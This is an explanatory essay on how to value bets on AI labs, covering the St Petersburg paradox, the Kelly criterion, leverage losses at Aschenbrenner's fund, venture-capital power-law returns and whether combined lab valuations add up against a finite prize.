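The oldest answer is that extra money matters less the more one has. The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that 20 million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than 10 million. He also tried assuming that the value of money rises with its square root, which makes his version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm instead, so that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. A millionaire with those preferences would pay about $21 to play the game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on.

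The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that these gentler versions fail if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the declining value of money, because the expected value becomes infinite again. Only an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter prevents this however fast the prizes grow. With such a limit, though, someone close to it would take hardly any risk for a prize a thousand times larger. That may be reasonable for a billionaire buying luxuries, but it seems wrong for a donor whose money saves lives, because it implies that saving the last million people matters less than saving the first million.

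The second reply is that no bank has unlimited money. Philosophers mostly find this unsatisfying, because even a slight chance that the bank could pay makes the expected value infinite again, and because people can reasonably ask what they should do in an imaginary game. Investors can take the reply more seriously, since shares in a lab are claims on the output of a finite economy. But the limit may not be low enough to matter. A finite prize, such as $100 trillion or the reward Pascal's mugger promised, can still be large enough to dominate an expected-value calculation.

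The third is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores the roughly equal chance of dying within a day. That cuts the St Petersburg game off after 13 tosses and makes it worth $13. But the chances people ignore may not be the ones they ought to ignore. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is also far less likely than one in 10,000, yet some order always turns up. Nicholas Smith's modern version lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. It permits people to ignore small chances but does not require them to, so someone who counts them and pays a fortune to play has still done nothing irrational.

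Refusing to count small chances of big prizes has stranger consequences too. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to hold that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, having some larger finite good with that probability would be better. This implies that a one-in-10,000 chance of saving enough people is better than saving 1,000 people for sure. Many find that absurd, but Hájek and Jackson describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be extraordinarily averse to risk or have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They also cite an argument by Kosonen that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a series of trades that is sure to lose them money. Hájek and Jackson leave open whether fanaticism is right, and an investor probably doesn't need to settle it.

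### Most AI bets have ordinary odds

Few people who invest in AI labs think they are taking a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Sergey's estimates came to about 2% for a given lab, which is 200 times Buffon's threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, isn't relying on a tiny probability either. *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told his investors in November 2026 that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028, though he may be wrong.

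Comparing AI investment to Pascal's wager can be unfair to the investors, even when they invite the comparison. People take a 2% chance of fire seriously when they buy insurance. Someone who thinks these investors are mistaken has to argue that the true odds are lower, the prize is smaller, or the shares cost too much.

But investors who assume 2% odds and a finite prize can no longer ignore the price. If a critic argues that the odds are lower, they can't reply that even a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough.

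### The Kelly stake

A bet can be well worth taking even if it would be terrible to stake all one's money on it. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a repeatable, favourable bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose each dollar staked wins b dollars of profit with probability p and is otherwise lost. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth every time multiplies that wealth by (1 + bf) after a win and by (1 − f) after a loss. Over many bets, a share p of them will be wins, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

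G = p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would neither raise nor lower G. Setting the derivative to zero gives

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

If that comes out negative, the right stake is zero.

A bet with a 2% chance of winning 1,000 times the stake has an expected profit of about $19 per dollar. The Kelly stake is 0.02 − 0.98/1,000, or 1.9% of wealth. If the win were a million times the stake instead, the expected profit per dollar would rise to nearly $20,000, but the Kelly stake would rise only to 2.0%. It can never exceed 2%, the probability of winning, because a larger payoff only shrinks the amount subtracted from that probability. An investor who cared only about expected value would stake everything in both cases and have a 98% chance of being broke after one bet.

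The share price still matters to a Kelly investor. If the price rises tenfold, the same success pays about 99 times the stake, and the Kelly stake falls to 1.0%. At about twenty times the original price, the Kelly stake falls to zero.

The formula relies on strong assumptions, namely that the gambler knows p and b, can repeat the bet many times with independent results, and reinvests what is left. At 2% odds, an investor wins one bet in 50 on average, and a Kelly investor who won one and lost 49 would finish with almost eight times the starting wealth. But nobody will get to invest in 50 separate races to AGI, and bets on several labs in the same race would tend to fail together. The justification for using the formula on a single bet has to be Bernoulli's, that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. The formula also gives the stake as a share of the investor's whole wealth. A pension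 scheme that puts 0.5% of its assets in a venture fund has staked only 0.5%, even if the fund bets all of its money on one lab.

Mistakes about p are costly, especially for confident people. Someone who thinks a double-or-nothing bet has a 90% chance of winning should stake 80% of their wealth on it. If the true chance is 60%, the bet is still favourable, but at that stake their wealth will shrink by about 25% per bet in the long run. Many gamblers therefore stake half the Kelly amount or less.

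The New York Times (2003) described an example by the mathematician John Allen Paulos that shows what overbetting does. An investor with $10,000 buys a newly listed share every week, sells it at the end of the week and puts all the money into another. Half of the shares rise 80% and half fall 60%, an average gain of 10% a week. After a year, investors who do this have about $1.4 million on average, because a few of them make enormous gains. The typical investor, with 26 good weeks and 26 bad ones, has $1.95. Someone who risks only a fifth of their money each week typically finishes with about $17,000.

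### Bankman-Fried and the altruist's objection

Altruists have a serious objection to the Kelly criterion. A second million dollars may benefit its owner less than the first, but if it goes to charity it may save about as many lives. A single donor usually provides a small part of a good cause's funding, so the cause loses little if that donor goes broke. Such a donor should therefore judge bets by the expected amount given and accept much more risk than the Kelly criterion allows.

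Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune, argued this publicly in 2020, saying he would bet well above the Kelly stake. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With a caveat, Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to something enormously valuable.

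He was right about the expected value. After ten rounds of staking everything on a 51% double-or-nothing bet, it is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Each round has ordinary odds, yet a player who always stakes everything ends up relying on a tiny chance of a huge prize, as Pascal did. The Kelly stake on this bet is 2% of the player's money.

The altruist's objection is strongest when the donor is small and the losses fall on nobody else. Neither was true of FTX. Its founder had become one of the largest funders of his favoured causes, and the exchange had let his trading firm use its customers' deposits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted the founder of fraud a year later. His attitude to risk gave him little reason to keep reserves, though it doesn't explain the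 fraud.

One of Bankman-Fried's bets was very good, but FTX went bankrupt before the investment made most of its gains. FTX had put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. In 2024, the bankrupt company's administrators sold the stake, about 8% of Anthropic, for a total of about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. If later rounds had diluted the stake to 4%, it would have been worth nearly $39 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, several times the money missing from customers' accounts.

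### Situational Awareness and the forced sale

Aschenbrenner's fund went through a milder version of this in 2026. He had left OpenAI in 2024, published a long essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, that predicted AGI within a few years, and started the fund with about $225 million from backers including the Collison brothers, founders of the payments company Stripe. It invested mostly in suppliers to the AI boom, such as data center operators, memory chipmakers and power companies. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the fund's assets passed $20 billion and that it was using leverage to multiply its bets roughly fourfold. *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (AsiaOne, 2026) put its peak size at $45 billion. The higher figure may include more of what it bought with borrowed money.

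AI infrastructure shares fell sharply in July. On July 24, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fall was a buying opportunity and a good time to add money, AsiaOne reported. Within a week, the fund had sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. According to the November letter that Dina described, the fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter after fees. At the end of September, it was still up 88.5% since January.

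Those figures are consistent because the yearly one describes only investors who were in from the start. An investor who put in $100 in January had about $539 at the end of June, $178 at the end of July and $188.50 at the end of September. One who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 three months later and needed a gain of 186% to break even.

Leverage can ruin an investor whose forecast is right, because the lender can force a sale before the forecast comes true. Suppose an investor has $25, borrows $75 and buys $100 of shares, and the lender requires the investor's own money to be at least a fifth of the value of the shares. If the shares fall 20% to $80, the investor still owes $75 and has $5 left. The lender then makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash. An investor with no more cash has to sell $55 of the shares to repay debt, leaving $25 of shares and $20 of debt. If the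 shares then return to their original price, the remaining $25 becomes $31.25, and the investor has $11.25 after the debt. The investor has lost 55%, while one who hadn't borrowed would have lost nothing.

A large fund's own selling also pushes prices down, which can set off more margin calls, and buyers who know it must sell will offer less. Bawa (2026) reported in an analyst's newsletter, *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, that Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks while the shares it was selling kept rising. If that is right, much of the recovery went to Citadel and its buyers.

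Stanciuc concluded that poor risk management undid the fund, and that its thesis about AI may well be right. The size of the borrowing supports this. At four-to-one leverage, a 17% fall in share prices loses about two thirds of an investor's money, and shares can easily fall that far for reasons unrelated to when AGI will arrive. But the thesis and the borrowing were partly connected. The more certain an investor is of a forecast, the larger the stake that looks sensible, and a larger stake is harder to sustain if the forecast comes true later than expected.

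To protect itself, the fund had bet on falls in the chipmaker Micron and in software shares, but those bets failed to offset its losses, according to Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a Chinese account of the November letter. But the fund had also first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, when the company was valued at about $60 billion, and at the November 2026 offer price that investment had risen about 14.8 times. The sale to Citadel covered only listed shares, so the fund still had its unlisted Anthropic stake when the price went up.

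After the crash, Aschenbrenner's forecasts became bolder, but he became more cautious about staking money. Huxiu reported that he expected the leading labs' combined annualized revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. His fund no longer borrows from brokers or bets on price falls, and it is hiring a chief risk officer, though he hasn't ruled out more modest borrowing in future. According to Dina, he summed up the policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". A Kelly investor would agree, because a stake set by the Kelly formula is never large enough for a single loss to cause ruin.

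The fund held its exposure through options, which give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Someone who buys an option with their own cash can lose only what it cost, so a fall in the market can't force them to sell. But options expire, and if AI shares soar a month after the expiry date, the buyer gets nothing.

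## Venture capital's reliance on rare large wins

To price a prize with no stated limit, an investor has to know how quickly the odds fall as the prize grows, and nobody has those figures for AGI. But venture capitalists have invested in young companies for decades, and some of their results are public. Most of these companies lose money, and returns tend to follow a power law, meaning that a few investments produce most of the total gain. If one success can pay for a hundred failures, missing the winner may seem a worse mistake than overpaying for it.

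### The tail exponent

Analysts usually describe such returns with a Pareto distribution. Let X be what an investment returns as a multiple of its cost, and m the smallest return the model covers. The chance of beating some multiple x is then

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where α is called the tail exponent. Doubling the target return divides the odds of reaching it by 2^α, so a low α means that huge wins are relatively common. When α is 1, the odds halve with each doubling, as they do in the St Petersburg game.

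Sorting returns into bands (1 to 2 times the money, 2 to 4 times, 4 to 8 times and so on) shows how the average return depends on α. Returns in each band are twice as large as in the one before and 2^α times less likely, so each band adds 2/2^α times as much to the average as the one before. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and if α is below 1, each band adds more than the last, so the average is infinite in both cases. If α is above 1, the amounts shrink and the average is αm/(α − 1).

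The variance measures how widely returns spread around their average. It depends on the squares of the returns, so each band adds 4/2^α times as much to it as the one before, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

If the true average is infinite, a sample's average keeps rising as the sample grows, because larger and larger wins turn up. Even if the true average is finite, a sample's average can be almost as misleading. Suppose α is 1.05 and m is 1, so that the model covers only investments that at least return their cost. The true average return is 21 times the money invested, but about 70% of that comes from returns above 1,000 times, which only one such investment in 1,400 achieves. A sample of 200 successful investments will probably include none of these, and its average will be far too low. If the sample happens to include a 5,000-fold return, its average will be too high.

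Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* (2015), an essay on a blog about venture capital, gives a simple reason why returns might follow this pattern. Suppose that successful startups grow at a continuous rate g, and that investors sell them at random moments, after i years on average. The chance of holding a startup for more than t years is e^(−t/i), and by then its value has multiplied by e^(gt). Combining the two gives

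P(X > x) = x^(−1/(gi))

so the tail exponent is 1/(gi). With growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, it is 0.96, and the average return is infinite. But this assumes that a company can keep growing at the same rate however large it gets, which was also the weak point in Durand's treatment of growth stocks. The essay's author concedes that growth slows in reality.

Real returns have a ceiling, though it can be high. In *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy*, Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023) put the return on the first outside investment in Google at about 20,000 times the money invested. They describe a gain of about 400 times on the design-software company Figma as large by recent standards.

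### What the records contain

One of the largest sets of results comes from Correlation Ventures, a firm that uses data to choose its investments. Levine (2014) published its figures for more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013 in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*. Investors lost money on 65% of them and made at least ten times their money on 4%. At those odds, a fund with 20 investments has a 44% chance of having no tenfold win. Levine, a venture capitalist who has invested alongside Correlation, calculated that an average $100 million fund would have turned its money into about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year.

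Correlation later repeated the exercise with more recent data. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that almost two thirds of financings still lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times or more, even though technology shares had done very well that decade. Both datasets count financings, so a company that raised money four times appears four times, at four different prices.

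Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, has shared results for about 7,000 investments those funds made between 1985 and 2014. Evans reports in *In praise of failure* that about half lost money. Some 6% returned at least ten times their cost and produced 60% of all the money returned. Dixon (2015) adds in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* that these investments received only 4.5% of the money invested, so a dollar in one of them returned about 13 times as much as the average dollar.

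The best funds stood out mainly for the size of their wins. Evans reports that in funds that made more than five times their money overall, the investments that returned at least tenfold averaged 64 times their cost, compared with 27 times in funds that made three to five times their money. The best funds also lost money on more of their investments than merely good ones did.

Abe Othman studied earlier and smaller bets at AngelList, a platform through which individuals and small funds invest in startups. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) covered 1,808 investments made before a company's Series C, usually its third large funding round. Among the investments that had made money, he estimated a probability density exponent of 2.3. The tail exponent is always one lower, so here it is 1.3 and the average return is finite.

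Othman also tried a log-normal distribution, which arises when company values rise and fall by random percentages. It matched the data for returns up to about ten times the original investment but predicted too few larger ones. The best investment had returned over 100 times the original amount, which would be "virtually impossible" under a log-normal distribution. His case for a power law therefore depends on the very large wins, for which there is the least data.

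Each of these records has biases. Horsley Bridge chose its funds carefully, which may be why only half of its investments lost money. *Some more data on Venture outcomes* (Levine, 2014) describes another fund investor's records of more than 3,000 companies. The records include only companies that the funds had already exited, and the investor thought its funds were better than average. Commercial databases can suffer from survivorship bias because they often add a company's early rounds only after it becomes well known, so companies that failed quietly may never be included.

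AngelList avoids that problem by recording each deal as it happens, but many of the gains in its data are unrealized, meaning that nobody has sold the shares yet. AngelList generally values these shares at the price of the company's latest funding round. A struggling startup that can't raise money may therefore still be valued at what investors originally paid, and a successful one at a price its shareholders couldn't get.

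### Whether the average is finite

Analysts' estimates of the tail exponent α fall on both sides of 1. Reaction Wheel derived a value of 0.88 from Correlation's summary figures, which would make the average return infinite. Farina and colleagues, who work at the venture firm Moonfire, used much the same evidence and settled on 1.05, which would make it finite. The Reaction Wheel essay puts the error in such estimates at 0.1 to 0.2, so the two are compatible, and the data can't show whether α is above or below 1.

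Othman's own results also differ. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), he used a model of startup growth fitted to AngelList data to argue that missing the best seed investment, made when a company is just starting, could cause "theoretically infinite" regret. Six months later, his direct estimate of 1.3 implied a finite average. The second study also included later rounds, whose returns have less time to build up, and this may explain part of the gap.

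Othman wrote that an infinite average return would have the "unsettling implication" that any early-stage investment is worth making at any price. This is the same unbounded-payoff reasoning, based on the history of startups instead of hopes for AGI.

A limit on returns makes the average return finite. The table gives the average for investments that at least recover their cost, assuming that their returns follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and that any return above the limit is reduced to the limit.

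| Tail exponent | No limit | Limit of 1,000 times | Limit of 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (Reaction Wheel) | infinite | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.05 (Farina and colleagues) | 21 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 (Othman) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Even with the lowest exponent, a 1,000-fold limit on growth lowers the average multiple on investments that don't lose money to 11.8. About two thirds of investments lose money, and if those return nothing, the average across all investments is about 4. An investor who paid more than four times the usual price would then expect to lose money. The argument that price doesn't matter holds only if the exponent is low and there is no realistic limit on how much a company can grow.

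### A few bets or many

Peter Thiel, who turned $500,000 of Facebook shares into about $1.1 billion, thinks power-law returns favour a few concentrated bets. He advises investors to choose "seven or eight promising companies" that could each return ten times the money. Reaction Wheel quotes him as saying that investors can have enough conviction about only a few businesses, so an investor who buys a hundred has probably been thinking sloppily.

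Dave McClure, who founded the startup investor 500 Startups, argued that if only 1% or 2% of startups become "unicorns", worth $1 billion or more, a fund needs to make at least 50 to 100 investments to have a reasonable chance of investing in one.

Othman tested Thiel's advice by repeatedly drawing ten investments at random from his 1,808. Buying equal amounts of everything beat 66% of the ten-company portfolios before fees, and 74% after each one's usual fees. But this result describes the typical concentrated investor. On average, the random portfolios must have matched the market before fees, because a few very lucky ones made up for the rest. The best of 50,000 made about 19 times its money. The test also chose companies at random, which Thiel wasn't recommending.

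Broader portfolios also did better in practice. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, examined 10,665 portfolios on AngelList. Investors with five companies or fewer typically made nothing, while those with more than five typically made 9.1% a year. The mean return also rose with the number of companies, which shouldn't happen if investors pick equally well and the true average is finite. They took this as evidence that the true average is infinite, but conceded that better investors might hold more companies. AngelList sells a broad fund, so it had an interest in the result.

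Concentration pays only if investors can pick the winners. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of 8,249 investors with random portfolios drawn from the same years, industries and regions. The real portfolios were no more likely to have very high returns, and the best of them did no better than the best random portfolios would be expected to do.

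That finding is evidence against Thiel's view, though the measure was crude. Knicker and colleagues had no valuations, so they estimated each return by dividing the size of a company's next funding round by the size of the current one. This ratio covers only the step from one round to the next, so it could easily miss an investor's skill at finding companies that grow a thousandfold over ten years.

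Investors who believe the average payoff is infinite have an especially strong reason to spread their money. *An unexpected stochastic dominance (2022)* proves that, for independent Pareto bets with an infinite average, a mixture is at least as likely as a single bet to beat any target. Under those conditions, no target, however large, justifies putting everything into one company. The proof doesn't apply directly to AI labs because their fortunes are far from independent.

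Spreading money across more companies helps a fund less when returns have a low ceiling. Farina and colleagues simulated funds in which no investment could return more than 50 times its cost. A fund's chance of doubling rose with the number of companies it held, up to about 40, and then fell. Under their assumptions, the average investment returns about 1.7 times its cost, and a fund with hundreds of investments will end up close to that average, so it will rarely double.

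### What the winner cost

Neither strategy protects an investor who overpays. Suppose a fund makes 100 equal bets. If 99 return nothing and one returns 200 times its cost, the fund doubles its money. If the winner's shares had cost ten times as much, the same bet would have bought a tenth as many and returned 20 times its cost. The fund would have got back only 20% of its money, even though the winner had done just as well.

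A concentrated investor who put the same money into eight of those companies, including the winner, would have made 25 times their money at the low price and 2.5 times at the high one. But eight companies chosen at random would include the winner only 8% of the time, so the average result is the same as the broad fund's at either price. The investor would need to be about ten times better than chance at picking the winner to justify paying ten times as much for it.

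Expensive startups seem to be better companies. Walker's *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* uses data from Carta, which keeps share records for startups. Of the startups in the top quarter by seed valuation, 5.6% became unicorns, compared with 1.5% of those just below the middle. But about 6% of the startups in every price group reached 50 times their seed valuation at some point, so the more expensive ones were no more likely to multiply an investor's money fiftyfold.

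*Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) found much the same in more than 6,000 early financings from 2015 to 2021. Companies in the most expensive tenth were slightly more likely to raise money later at a higher share price (55% versus 49%), but the entry price had no clear link to the chance of a tenfold return. Othman concluded that founders capture most of the value of looking promising, because investors pay them more for it.

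These results offer some reassurance to investors who pay high prices, since the expensive deals weren't worse. But they come from a period when expensive deals were priced lower. In *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money* (April 2026), Walker put the median for the top 5% of seed rounds at $174 million, up from $62 million a year earlier. If those figures are valuations, a fiftyfold gain now requires a company worth $8.7 billion instead of $3.1 billion, before dilution.

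Paying less for a stake also depends less on luck than finding a company that becomes very large. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investors, argues that buyers can learn to negotiate better prices and that small savings add up across a portfolio. This is harder with the most promising companies, because their founders can choose other investors.

### Billion-dollar first rounds

Some new AI labs have raised their first funding at valuations far above any in these records. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. The company was three months old and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so its investors were betting on what a small group of researchers might eventually produce.

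By April 2025, investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion, although it had not released a product. On paper, its first backers' stakes were worth about six times what they had paid, before dilution. That gain depended on what later investors were willing to pay, which is also a weakness of AngelList's unrealized returns. A few months later, the company's co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta.

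Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It released its first product, a tool for customising AI models, that October, but several co-founders soon left, some to return to OpenAI. When a lab's value lies mostly in its staff, investors can lose much of what they paid for even if its technology hasn't failed.

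A venture-style win was still possible at these prices. Ignoring dilution, a hundredfold gain from a $5 billion valuation would require a valuation of $500 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both passed. From $12 billion, it would require $1.2 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth in May 2026.

### How much room is left

For a hundredfold gain, investors who bought into Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would need the valuation to reach about $96.5 trillion. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, though the comparison is a little unfair because a valuation is a price for all future profits and output is a yearly flow. If investors paid 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $3.9 trillion a year, or some 3% of today's world output. If later share sales diluted the May investors by 40%, the valuation needed for a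 hundredfold gain would rise to about $161 trillion.

Such a gain might be possible if AI made the world economy many times larger. But an investor who expects this relies on a forecast about AGI that has little support in the history of venture capital. Othman limited his claims about infinite averages to the earliest investments. In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), he said that missing a good seed deal might mean missing a 5,000-fold return, while missing one at Series D, a much later round, might mean missing a fivefold return. Young companies grow faster, and their investors have more time for that growth to compound.

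If an investment can return at most five times its cost, at least one in five has to succeed for the investor to break even. One success can't cover 99 failures, so a fund needs companies that will probably do well.

The best reply is that investors have raised similar objections before and missed enormous gains. Aschenbrenner's 14.8-fold gain on Anthropic started from a valuation of about $60 billion. Listed companies can also multiply in value from a high starting point. The chipmaker Nvidia first reached a value of $1 trillion in 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. An investor who refused to buy anything that already looked huge would have missed both gains.

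Both examples show that late investors can make money, but they are weaker support for paying any price, because they are winners picked with hindsight. SoftBank also came late to WeWork, investing at a valuation of $47 billion in 2019, and lost nearly all of that investment. Price also affected how much the late investors in the winners gained. Someone who had bought into Anthropic at $600 billion instead of $60 billion would have made about 1.5 times their money rather than 14.8 times. For a buyer at $965 billion to make 14.8 times, the company would have to be worth at least $14.3 trillion.

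## Betting when many labs could win

An investor who is certain that some AI company will be worth tens of trillions of dollars still has to decide which one to back. The size of the prize doesn't help with that choice or with deciding what to pay, because it is a reason to bet on every company that might win. Critics of Pascal's wager identified a version of this many-contenders problem centuries ago.

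### The many-gods objection

The 18th-century philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could argue the same way. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, spells this out with two possible gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. If each has some chance of existing and offers an infinite reward, following either religion has infinite expected utility, so the wager can't settle which to choose.

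The argument still seems to count against believing in neither god. Some critics therefore add a third god, who saves only sceptics. Even if nobody believes in this god, the possibility that it exists gives unbelief infinite expected utility too.

If the winning lab's owners would get an infinite profit, a share in any lab with any chance of winning is worth an infinite amount. That holds equally for Anthropic, a two-person startup with a one-in-a-billion chance, and companies that nobody has founded yet.

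The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that the rival source of reward could be a machine instead of a god, one that gives everyone infinite pleasure whatever they believe. Similarly, if an AI would make everyone immensely rich whether or not they owned shares, investors would have little reason to buy them.

### Choosing by probability, or buying them all

One reply is to rank bets with infinite payoffs by their odds and back whichever contender is most likely to win. The philosopher Schlesinger proposed this rule for Pascal's wager. Sorensen, another philosopher, objected that it was ad hoc, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bartha with later giving it a proper foundation.

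Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a finite number large enough to outweigh everything else. Probabilities then matter without any extra rule, and the best choice in practice is to bet on the most likely god, whatever you would lose if the bet failed. He doesn't think this saves Pascal's argument, because he sees no good reason to think the Christian god is more probable than the sceptic's.

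Investors differ from Pascal's gambler in that they can buy any fraction of a lab, and the same money buys a larger fraction of a cheaper one. Suppose a whole lab costs c and has a probability p of winning a prize H. Each dollar invested then has an expected payoff of

p × H / c

The prize, H, is the same whichever lab wins, so the better buy is the lab with the higher chance of winning per dollar of valuation. A lab with a 20% chance at a valuation of $2 trillion is a worse buy than one with a 1% chance at $32 billion, the reported valuation of Safe Superintelligence in 2025. But if the smaller lab's chance is 0.3%, it becomes slightly the worse buy. Hardly anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 0.3% chance, and believing in a bigger prize doesn't help an investor do so.

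Investors have a mixed record of judging such odds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) cites Anthropic investor Anjney Midha as saying that more than 20 firms turned the company down in its early days.

Investors can also buy stakes in all the contenders. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compared this approach to buying an index fund. Investors then don't have to pick a winner, but they can't buy stakes in companies that don't exist yet, and they can invest in Google DeepMind only by buying shares in Alphabet as a whole.

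A believer in Pascal's wager can avoid having to choose one religion if all the religions share some core belief that is enough for salvation. The closest equivalent for investors is to own the suppliers that every lab needs, as Aschenbrenner's fund mostly did. Sergey doubts that this would pay as well as it seems. If a future company invented AGI and had to buy everyone else's chips to run it, the chip owners would make some money, but the inventor would probably keep most of the value.

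If the prize is infinite, neither reply limits the price, because five shares of infinite value are together worth at least as much as one.

### The adding-up test

A finite prize limits how much all the labs together can be worth. Suppose that winning is worth $20 trillion today to the winner's owners, and that there is a 50% chance that one of the existing labs wins. The labs' individual chances must add up to 50%, so the prospect of winning makes them worth at most 0.5 × $20 trillion, or $10 trillion, combined. If there are five labs with equal chances, that is at most $2 trillion each.

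The other 50% covers the chance that nobody builds AGI in time and the chance that a newcomer does, which people easily forget. Sergey lists a newcomer winning among the risks to investors, but then gives five current labs a 20% chance each, which adds up to 100% and leaves no chance for anyone else.

The assumed present value of $20 trillion is high, about four times the value of Apple, the most valuable listed company in November 2026. At a 10% discount rate, it equals roughly $52 trillion in 2036. If shares then sold for 25 times yearly profit, the winner would need to earn about $2.1 trillion a year.

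Anthropic's first day of trading ended at $97.17 a share, or about $1.75 trillion for the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Those figures imply about 18 billion shares, so the December 2 price of $112.71 given in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) values the company at about $2.03 trillion. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). SpaceX and Alphabet are harder to compare because nobody knows how much of their value belongs to their labs.

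If a lab had no source of value other than the prize, dividing its valuation by the prize would give the chance of winning needed to justify that valuation.

| Value of winning, today | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| $20 trillion | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| $100 trillion | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

If present labs have a 50% chance between them, a $5 trillion prize can't justify these prices. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would need a 66% chance, even if Google DeepMind, xAI and every Chinese lab had none. A $20 trillion prize makes the prices reasonable. If five labs have equal chances, that prize justifies a valuation of up to $2 trillion each. Anthropic is almost exactly at that limit, and OpenAI is well below it. Justifying their combined valuation takes a prize of at least about $16 trillion. That is enormous but finite, so investors can defend these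 valuations without assuming an unbounded payoff.

The percentages in the table are also too high, because both companies already sell a lot of AI. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's value on November 20 at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. An investor willing to pay ten times sales for the existing business would have needed future growth to justify the other three quarters of the price. Some of that growth could come from selling more of its existing products.

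The inputs change quickly. In *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, Duprey (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within four trading days. If the prize is $20 trillion, losing nearly $500 billion in value is equivalent to a drop of about 2.5 percentage points in the company's chance of winning, though its position among the labs had presumably hardly changed. Duprey partly attributed the fall to rising yields on government bonds, which make distant profits worth less today. By December 2 the shares had more than recovered the loss.

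The limit still applies to an investor who buys a stake in every lab. If five labs are valued at $2 trillion each, an investor who buys 1% of each pays $100 billion for a 50% chance of owning 1% of the prize. That share would be worth $200 billion, so the investor breaks even on average. If each lab is valued at $4 trillion, the same stakes cost $200 billion, and the investor loses half of that on average.

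A market can fail the test even if each investor in it is consistent. Each lab's price may be set by the investors most optimistic about that lab, and the odds that Anthropic's investors give it and OpenAI's investors give it may not add up to a sensible total. Someone who noticed this could try to profit by betting against both labs, but that is difficult while OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded. If a single investor buys shares in both labs and their odds fail the test, that investor is being inconsistent, because both estimates are their own.

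### If several labs share the prize

Several labs may win. Suppose five labs are sure to split any profit equally, and there is still a 50% chance that the total is $20 trillion. Each lab is again worth $2 trillion in expectation, but a 50% chance of $4 trillion is a much safer bet than a 10% chance of the full $20 trillion.

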